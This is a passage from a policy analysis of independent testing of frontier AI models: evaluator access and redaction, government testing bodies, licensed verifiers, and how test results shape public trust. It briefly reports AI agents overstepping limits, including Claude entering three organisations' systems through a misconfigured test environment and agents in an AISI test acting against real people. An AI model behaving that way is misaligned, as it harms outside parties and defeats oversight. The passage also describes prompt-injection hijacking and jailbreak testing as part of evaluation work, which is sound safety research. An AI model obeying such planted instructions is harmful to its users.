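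Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models operate. New evaluators, who might bring a different point of view, therefore have the least freedom. OpenAI said that it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

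A developer's right to redact can still change what readers conclude, because the same fact may be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose an evaluator finds that the hospital model's success rate jumped from 65% to 90% after the developer used a new training method. The developer has a commercial reason to hide the method, but the jump matters to anyone trying to predict how the next model will perform. The evaluator could publish the two rates and state that it has left out the cause. If the developer removed the rates as well, readers would have only the evaluator's word that something was wrong.

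Apollo's agreement with OpenAI addresses part of this problem. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo must either independently confirm anything employees tell it in conversation or get a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but an employee's warning about a problem that left no written record might reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

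Editing can also soften a report without removing any findings. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of an outside report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data. The researchers said their main conclusions remained. Such changes might matter little to a regulator reading for facts, but they could give a different impression to a member of the public who reads only the summary.

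Kalkar and colleagues propose deciding in advance who sees how much of an evaluation report. The company and the body that oversees IVOs would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court that needed to act on it. Anyone resolving a dispute would see the parts that concern it. The public would get a statement giving the scope, overall result and limitations in a fixed format, so readers would notice if a developer dropped the section on limitations. A company could contest a finding before a panel of other evaluators, but unresolved disagreements would stay on the record.

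### Protecting secrets

The companies have good reasons to be cautious. An evaluator with access to model weights or training methods is one more target for thieves, and an evaluator that works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Brundage and colleagues mention at least two leading AI companies that have lost research secrets to theft. If criminals stole a version of the hospital model without its protections from an evaluator, they could use it to cause the harm the evaluation was supposed to prevent.

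Some of the measures under discussion would damage the evaluations. Reuters reports that the talks covered having company employees observe embedded teams. Staff would speak less freely in front of a colleague, and the company could learn which tests to prepare for. Another idea was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would be a minor restriction if it applied only to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR could not work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would lose one of the few groups able to compare them.

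Other industries have better ways to share confidential information. Before a merger, companies often let a small "clean team" study a rival's secrets in a sealed environment, and keep its members out of decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI audits, with company-issued devices, work on the premises and different auditors for different secrets. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body overseeing independent verification organizations (IVOs) check their security before they see any confidential information, and revoke their status if they mishandle it.

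Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, could reduce how much evaluators and developers need to trust each other. An evaluator can use one to test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried this with software called PySyft, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The method would suit tests with secret questions better than investigations of how a company makes decisions, which require people to read documents and talk to staff.

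When a company still objects to a request, Kalkar and colleagues would require it to propose an alternative, such as a summary or a sample, and let the arbitration authority decide. They borrow this from the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets online platforms ask to amend researchers' data requests. The company could protect secrets that an evaluator doesn't need, but it couldn't refuse a request just by claiming confidentiality.

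### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who test a model's protections without an invitation usually break the developer's terms of use, because they have to behave somewhat like attackers. Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії* describes a 2024 open letter in which more than 100 researchers complained that they risked being sued or losing their accounts. They asked AI companies for a legal safe harbour (a promise not to sue over good-faith research) and a technical one (a promise not to ban the accounts used for it).

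The case for both is that uninvited researchers are the only evaluators a developer does not select. They can look at subjects the company would rather avoid and publish without its consent. Without protection, careful academics with something to lose are the most likely to stop, while criminals carry on. Computer security has already moved in this direction. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, though a company can still sue.

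The main objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. A developer can't tell why someone is asking a model for help with a nerve agent, so a blanket ban on closing accounts would be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour targeted safe harbours, limited to people who follow established practices. Researchers might have to register beforehand, avoid touching other people's systems and report serious flaws privately first. Registration would bring back some of the gatekeeping criticised in the letter, unless a university or public body ran it instead of the developer.

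Brundage and colleagues also warn against creating a liability gap, in which nobody is legally responsible for harm that an evaluator causes. Evaluators can cause serious harm when they run powerful agents. Irregular's badly configured test environment, for example, helped Claude enter three organisations' systems. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would give licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That immunity would apparently cover even gross carelessness. A safe harbour that covered honest testing and unwelcome findings, but left evaluators liable for careless damage, would protect their independence with less risk to everyone else.

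Employees who talk to evaluators may need protection too. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three staff in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, a right to interview staff is of little use to evaluators, whatever the reason for the dismissals. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people within the company, but its list of recipients does not include private evaluators.

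## Government testing bodies and licensed private verifiers

An evaluator invited by a developer gets only the access that the developer agrees to. A government can reduce this dependence by testing models itself or by licensing private bodies to test them. The United States is trying both, but federal testers rely on voluntary cooperation. Most of the new state laws regulate auditors without requiring any AI company to hire one.

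### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that every major American developer was now participating in voluntary testing before release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators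 from other agencies can take part.

The developer decides whether to submit a model and what to do about the findings. CAISI can't delay a release or order a change. It also has no permanent basis in law, so an administration can redirect its work without a vote in Congress.

CAISI's publications depend largely on a model's country of origin. The administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, as NIST explained when it released one on DeepSeek. The original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI's reports on Chinese models include American models mainly for comparison.

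### CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Three weeks later, CAISI concluded in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model six months older, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older.

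CAISI ran the model on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommended. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up for errors. It also used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

To compare models evaluated on different tests, CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model 400 points higher on CAISI's scale has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower-scoring model has a 50% chance, the higher-scoring one has about a 91% chance.

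The individual scores, in per cent, included these:

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | Repair faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (public) | Build attacks on 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
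| CTF-Archive (public) | Solve capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed, because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private software test that CAISI wrote. The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 was also wider on PortBench, at 36 points compared with about 6 on SWE-bench Verified. Leaked answers may explain part of that difference, but the two tests also require different skills.

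Z.ai had published no results on GLM-5.2's cyber ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document trick an agent into working for an attacker. CAISI tested all three. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks without an obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone running an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so people could misuse it more easily than these tests suggest.

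A company choosing a model could learn things from this evaluation that the developer had not disclosed, but it could not verify some of them because PortBench and the safeguard tests are private. The evaluation also had no direct consequence for Z.ai, because CAISI had no authority over the company and nobody could recall the weights.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

Like CAISI, AISI relies on voluntary access. It writes its own tests and tries to choose models likely to match or exceed the best existing ones. In 2024, AISI said the science was too new for independent evaluators to certify a system as safe. It saw its role as checking companies' claims, helping them improve their safeguards and warning the government about new dangers. As a state body, it can draw on national security information that a private evaluator would not normally have.

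AISI publishes results on American models as well as Chinese ones, including the Zero Energy tests of OpenAI's models. It also published an account of the incident where agents in one of its own tests acted against real people and organisations. A testing body has little to gain from publicising such a failure, so the account is fairly good evidence that AISI does not publish only what suits it.

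In July 2026, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber ability. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a multi-step attack on a simulated network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The two bodies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network.

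### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the central role in a new testing scheme to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive networks. The text in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the scheme:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models.
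2. The NSA's director determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

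The scheme covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for new models. Congress could still require licences, however, and the administration keeps its powers under other laws. According to the Congressional Research Service, by July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that volunteers a model for testing could therefore face consequences if the results are worrying, which may discourage some from taking part.

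#### The confidential framework

The agencies finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, it was still unpublished on 10 September, and no release appears to have followed by early December. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish a result or even disclose that a review took place. However, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive".

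Keeping parts of the scheme secret would protect the questions from leaks and misuse, and it would let the NSA base tasks on intelligence about real attackers.

These reasons for secrecy apply to the test questions and some of the results, but not to the whole framework. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that the government should withhold details that would help attackers. But he sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the general criteria, and warns that people will suspect favouritism if they can't see why a model passed. The possible objection that developers could keep their models just below a published threshold is weak in a voluntary scheme, because a developer that wants to avoid the designation can stay out.

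Secrecy also causes problems for developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the criteria will not go through the usual public consultation. The firm also expects some foreign developers to hesitate to give a model to an American intelligence agency, and warns that a voluntary scheme can become a requirement in practice once most competitors have joined.

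#### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the classified test is badly designed, no qualified outsider could notice. The marking errors in SWE-bench Verified suggest this concern is realistic.

The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this to FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials approve it.

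An outside assessor would help most if it designed its own tests. Suppose the NSA's test misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time and an independent test does too. If their errors are unrelated, both miss it only 4% of the time. If the assessor just reruns the NSA's test, both still miss it close to 20% of the time. The research centres would also be less independent of the government than of industry, because they rely on the agencies that sponsor them.

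The government also wants to use these models. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model may be reluctant to publicise its dangers or delay its release, though it also has a strong reason to find out what the model can do.

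### Licensed verifiers and compulsory audits

Several states have turned to private verification instead. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the laws and proposals as of October 2026. Some of them create a duty to be audited, but most only set rules for the auditors:

| Measure | Status | Rules for verifiers | Duty on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | A state agency designates IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods | None |
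| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register by 2029 | None |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | The state may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers | Large frontier developers need a yearly audit from 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | None; a state commission studies whether IVOs would be useful | None |
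| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | The Attorney General would license IVOs | None |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI would license IVOs | Audits of frontier models twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | The Commerce Department would license IVOs | Very large frontier developers would need an assessment twice a year |

Illinois is the only state discussed here that has enacted an audit requirement, but its law does not designate a body to approve auditors. California has created an approval process for verifiers but does not require anyone to use the approved ones. A developer covered by the Illinois law could choose a California-designated firm to help show that its auditor is competent, but Kalkar and colleagues' account does not suggest that it would have to.

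The federal bills would combine a licence with a duty. The Great American AI Act would also override some state laws on AI governance. If Congress passed it in that form, it might replace the Illinois audits, depending on which state laws it overrode.

#### Incentives and criteria

A voluntary scheme has to give companies a reason to take part. Connecticut offers verified companies limited legal protection in the form of "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If criminals used the hospital developer's model to lock a hospital's records and the patients sued, the developer could cite its verification as evidence that it had acted responsibly. This could encourage careful testing, but it also makes a lenient verification more valuable. The protection would be easier to justify if it covered only the version and uses that the IVO had tested. Kalkar and colleagues recommend limiting every finding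 in this way, so that a verification of one model does not carry over to its successor.

The laws also differ over who sets the criteria. Connecticut's IVOs assess systems against standards set by the state, while the Ohio bill would let each IVO choose which risks to assess. A company could then choose a verifier that doesn't test for its system's worst problem. The hospital developer, for example, might choose one that tests for biased answers but not for hacking. Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers should decide which systems need independent verification, and that IVOs should not decide which risks call for government action.

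#### What happens after a bad result

An IVO can refuse to verify a product but has no authority to take it off the market. In a voluntary scheme, a company that fails loses only the benefits of verification. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a formal process in which the company responds to the findings and corrects the faults, and the IVO then tests again to check that the corrections work and have not caused new problems.

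A law can require an audit every year and still let a developer with a terrible report carry on, unless it gives someone the power to intervene. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", involving at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Capability evaluations are poorly suited to meeting that standard because they can show that a model is able to cause great harm, but provide little evidence of whether anyone is about to use it that way.

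#### Audits without a licence

The companies that signed the White House accord in September are meant to hire auditors before the compulsory audits begin. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to verify them, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits. In December, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Their board committees would aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027.

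The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Each company agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January, a month after the deadline for hiring its auditor. The first auditors may therefore start work before the standards they are supposed to check are complete.

### Capture by industry

A public testing body avoids the main conflict of interest that private auditors face when their clients pay them, because the government funds its work. It can still lose access, since an American developer that disliked a CAISI report could legally withhold its next model. A government that wants candid findings therefore needs to give its testers a legal right of access to models as well as funding.

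A public body may also rely on companies to write its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. Scale AI developed it in partnership with CAISI and tested about 30 models on it. The best models answered about 67% correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. Scale also sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025. CAISI worked on the test too, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked the questions, so these ties do not make it a bad test. But CAISI should have someone without ties to developers check it before using it to compare Meta's models with its competitors'.

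Developers can begin to capture private verifiers before anyone signs a contract. Kalkar and colleagues argue that most current laws and bills focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models, which lets a few developers shape the questions, the methods and what counts as good evidence. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants may have just as much need for an independent check, but that check would examine how the system works in the employer's own offices.

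There is a reasonable case for starting with frontier developers, since nobody else can test an unreleased model and a single failure could harm people who never used it. The objection is stronger as a warning about the profession's future, because verifiers that have only worked for frontier developers may lack the skills or methods to assess a hospital or a welfare office.

### Political pressure

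CAISI's recent history shows how vulnerable a public testing body can be to political disputes and leadership turnover. In April 2026, the administration pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had also left. The following month, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department that CAISI could not be without a leader at such a critical moment in the development of Chinese models.

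CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some think that closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Outsiders will find it hard to detect such interference while the reports remain unpublished.

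The Associated Press contrasts CAISI's testing of AI models with car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. A politician who wanted to hide a bad crash result would have to interrupt a routine that manufacturers and drivers already expect. CAISI has no comparable routine for American models, so a failure to publish results attracts less attention.

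Private verifiers have some protection from political pressure because a president can't dismiss their directors, but a government that licenses them can threaten to withdraw their licences. Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI would be the main licensing body, so verifiers would depend on an agency that has itself been under political pressure. Separate state licences reduce this risk, since a verifier that lost the federal government's favour could continue under California's designation. However, each state may apply different criteria.

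### Staff and speed

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. If each of its five partner companies releases a model every two months and a limited outside test costs $300,000 to $600,000, testing all 30 models would cost $9 million to $18 million a year. That would leave little or nothing for Chinese models, new tests or standards. Government costs may differ from these private estimates, but CAISI has to choose which models to examine.

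Pay is only one obstacle to recruiting experts. Burns moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to become director, and how that ended may deter other experts with well-paid jobs. Licensing lets governments draw on experts who earn private salaries, but it doesn't create more of them. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff. They propose training programmes and independent proficiency tests like those used by forensic laboratories, in which practitioners must show they can carry out an analysis correctly. Without such measures, California, Connecticut and Illinois could all be approving or relying on the same few people.

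Public testers have sometimes worked quickly. CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 within about three weeks of the model's release. Deeper tests take longer, so the order's 30 days would be enough for the first two stages of AISI's 2024 plan but probably not for the full red-teaming that could follow. A window that short suits automated cyber tests better than trials with human volunteers.

The compulsory audits may be too infrequent to keep up with model releases. If a developer releases a model every two months, a yearly audit in Illinois could come after five or six releases, and a six-monthly assessment under the FRONTIER AI Act could come after about three. These audits are better suited to checking whether a company follows its safety procedures than to deciding whether a model is ready for release. A regulator that relied on them for release decisions would often learn about a problem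 only after customers had been using the model for months.

### Combining public and private testing

British financial regulation offers a way to combine the two approaches. The Financial Conduct Authority can order a regulated firm to pay for a review by an independent "skilled person". Kalkar and colleagues based their panel for disputed IVO findings on this power. Lawmakers could go further and let an AI regulator order such a review whenever it doubted a developer's results. If the regulator suspected that the hospital developer had tested too few networks, it could ask a specialist firm to run a larger test, then decide for itself how to respond.

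Using outside reviewers would let a small public body call on technical staff it could not afford to employ permanently. It would also separate the person who tests from the official who decides, which the NSA scheme does not do. The regulator would have to approve the reviewer and the scope of the work, or the developer could steer the review towards easy questions. The regulator would also need enough experts of its own to recognise a poor report.

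The government could keep the tests that depend on classified information and leave the rest to licensed verifiers. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents rated a mixture of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. The survey measured opinion, and no comparable trial has tested whether mixed systems find more faults.

The federal bills move toward a system in which private bodies do the assessments and CAISI or its parent department licenses those bodies. CAISI would need much more money and a secure legal basis to license verifiers while continuing its own evaluations. The European Union has already given its AI Office most of the powers such a system needs.

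## How evaluation results affect public trust in developers

Most people will learn at most whether a model passed a test and who ran it. They trust the developer if they believe, for example, that it tests its models properly and keeps its promises. The developer is trustworthy if it actually does these things. The hospital developer could skip its safeguard evaluation and still win people's trust with good advertising. It could also test carefully but have nobody believe its reports, so that hospitals turn down a product that would have helped them find weaknesses in their networks.

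Evaluations help when people trust a developer more after favourable evidence and less after unfavourable evidence. If evaluations made people trust every developer more, including the careless ones, customers could end up worse off than with no evaluations, because they would take risks they now avoid. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) proposed outside audits, rewards for finding faults and shared records of incidents as ways for developers to "earn trust - if they are trustworthy".

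Avin and colleagues distinguish trust in a technology, which depends mainly on competence and reliability, from trust in people, which also depends on motives and integrity. A capability evaluation is direct evidence only about the model, so it reveals little about what the company will do when a rival releases something better. How the company handles the test is some evidence of its integrity, particularly if it publishes a bad score or keeps to a threshold when doing so costs it money.

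### When a pass should change someone's mind

A pass is informative only if careless developers would often have failed. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and 95% of these pass a test, while only 30% of the careless ones do. Out of 200 developers, 95 careful and 30 careless ones pass. An observer who knows nothing else about a developer that passes should raise their confidence that it is careful from 50% to 76% (95 out of 125). If a lenient tester passes 90% of the careless developers, 95 careful and 90 careless ones pass, and confidence should rise only to about 51%.

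The general rule is:

odds of being careful after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of careful developers ÷ pass rate of careless developers)

The ratio of careful developers' pass rate to careless developers' pass rate is about 3.2 for the strict tester and 1.06 for the lenient one. Testers can raise this ratio much more by failing more of the careless developers than by passing more of the careful ones. If the strict tester stopped failing any careful developers, a pass would justify 77% confidence that a developer is careful, up from 76%. If it cut the pass rate of careless developers from 30% to 10%, a pass would justify 90% confidence.

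A strict test also makes failure informative. Only five of the 75 developers that fail it are careful, so confidence that a developer is careful should fall from 50% to about 7% if that developer fails.

Members of the public usually can't tell how strict a tester is. Someone who thinks the strict and lenient testers are equally likely should be about 61% confident after a pass, which is too low if the tester was strict and too high if it was lenient. A good evaluator therefore needs visible proof of its strictness and independence, or careful developers will get little credit for choosing it.

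People can reasonably disagree about the same pass. Someone who initially believes that only one developer in ten is careful should put the chance that this developer is careful at 26% after a pass from the strict tester, and can remain sceptical without ignoring the evidence. Passing a second strict test would raise the first observer's estimate from 76% to about 91%, if the two tests' errors were independent.

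Nobody knows the real pass rates for AI developers, because measuring them would require an independent way to identify the careless ones. The pollution audits in Gujarat are a rare case where researchers had such a check. Auditors there reported 7% of plants over the limit when 59% were, so they passed at least 88% of the violators, close to the lenient tester's rate. A pass could raise the chance that a plant was within the limit from 41% to 44% at most.

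### What the polls measure

Surveys of Americans give very different figures for trust in AI companies, mainly because pollsters ask different questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers trust in the companies' leaders. Fathom's *AI Governance* covers whom people trust to govern AI, and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) includes a question on who should judge whether a model is safe. Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports a survey that predates ChatGPT.

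| Survey | Sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 US adults, 24–27 September 2026 | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, not at all 45% |
| Fathom | Americans, 2026 | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | Independent experts 71%, tech companies 61%, federal agencies 51%, elected officials 37% |
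| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, July 2026 | Whom do you trust more to determine whether a model is safe? | The US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to have an opinion 56% |
| Zhang and Dafoe | 2,000 US adults, June 2018 | How much confidence do you have in tech companies to develop AI? | A great deal or a fair amount 44% |

The gap between Quinnipiac's 24% and Fathom's 61% does not show that opinion changed within a year, because the polls asked about different groups. "Tech companies" may make people think of a favourite phone or search engine, while "the leaders of AI companies" may make them think of a few very rich people. Zhang and Dafoe found a similar pattern in 2018, when respondents had less confidence in each big company they were asked about than in tech companies in general. Someone could therefore cite one poll to argue that the public trusts the industry, or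 another to argue that it doesn't.

Asking the same questions repeatedly is better for tracking change. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults, found that 21% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time. This was about the same as in April 2025, although the share who used AI for research had risen from 37% to 51%. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that attitudes to AI had become less positive after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. People evidently use products they don't trust much, so a developer's sales are a poor measure of trust in it.

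#### Support for testing

Support for independent testing is far higher than trust in the companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The margin of error was 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Because the question mentioned slower development, the result is stronger evidence of support than general agreement that safety is good. In Verasight's survey, 89% wanted companies to be required to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted independent review before deployment.

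Other sponsors have a policy to promote. Fathom, a nonprofit, develops proposals for IVOs, which its *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* describes as a key part of its governance work. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reports that one such proposal ended up in a California bill. Fathom's 2025 survey included 2,036 interviews in August and September and had a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points. Kalkar and colleagues report that 67% of respondents had a positive impression of IVOs and 70% considered them "an important first step".

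Few respondents can have known much about IVOs before the interview, so their answers probably depended on how Fathom described IVOs. Fathom has some independence from the industry. According to its *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action*, it is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from corporations, including AI developers. But it could still want a particular answer for other reasons. *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*, Fathom's press release for its 2026 survey, warns that standard polling "tends to surface easy agreement on abstract principles".

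Pollsters can make it harder for people to simply agree with a proposal by making them choose between alternatives. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation of AI, did this in a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative offered, including no regulation. Gallup also found majority support for testing by independent experts in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership. Because sponsors with different aims reached the same broad conclusion, the support is probably real, even if the exact percentages depend on the wording.

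Public support for testing does not show that testing would make people trust developers. People may support restaurant inspections because they distrust restaurants, and still distrust them afterwards. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023 and found that people with more trust in AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. Support for testing may therefore partly reflect distrust. If trust reduces support for restrictions, which a single survey cannot establish, a run of well-publicised passes that increased trust could also weaken public support for the laws that require the tests.

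### Whether testing raises trust

To find out whether a test result changes trust, researchers need to show the result to some people and not to others, then compare the two groups. Most research on attitudes to AI doesn't do this. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4%, or about 31, used survey experiments. Only around a tenth focused specifically on trust, though the word appeared more than 100 times in the average paper.

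Two experiments have tested certification labels on AI products. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk et al., 2023) found, in a survey of 302 people, that a label significantly increased trust in an AI system and willingness to use it. The effect was stronger when more was at stake. *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but did increase it among people who trusted the issuing institution.

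The second result supports Avin and colleagues' argument that audits contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing has real consequences. It also suggests that a developer gains little from a certificate issued by an unfamiliar organisation. But both experiments tested labels on particular systems and did not measure whether a published capability evaluation changes what people think of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Respondents who see a label once in a survey may also react differently from customers who see it for years.

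Studies of other industries measure behaviour as well as opinion. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) put either a Fair Trade label or a placebo label on the same coffee in an American grocery chain. Sales of the two most popular coffees rose by almost 10% with the real label. Shoppers evidently believed the label enough to act on it, though they were buying a benefit for farmers rather than protection from harm.

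Restaurant inspections are a closer comparison, because a restaurant can get a bad result. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that revenue rose by about 6% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Customers responded to the grade and not just to the existence of inspections, which is how trust ought to work. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) showed that a large salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced had distorted the study's best-known estimate, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, which did not hold up with better data. The grades may therefore have changed where people ate without making them any safer.

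These studies make it plausible that a clear result from a trusted tester could change how people treat an AI developer, probably modestly. They are weak grounds for predicting the size of the effect, because diners can compare and easily switch among dozens of restaurants, while only a few companies make the most advanced AI models. The worst harms from those models would also fall on people who never chose to use them.

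### People who can read the evidence

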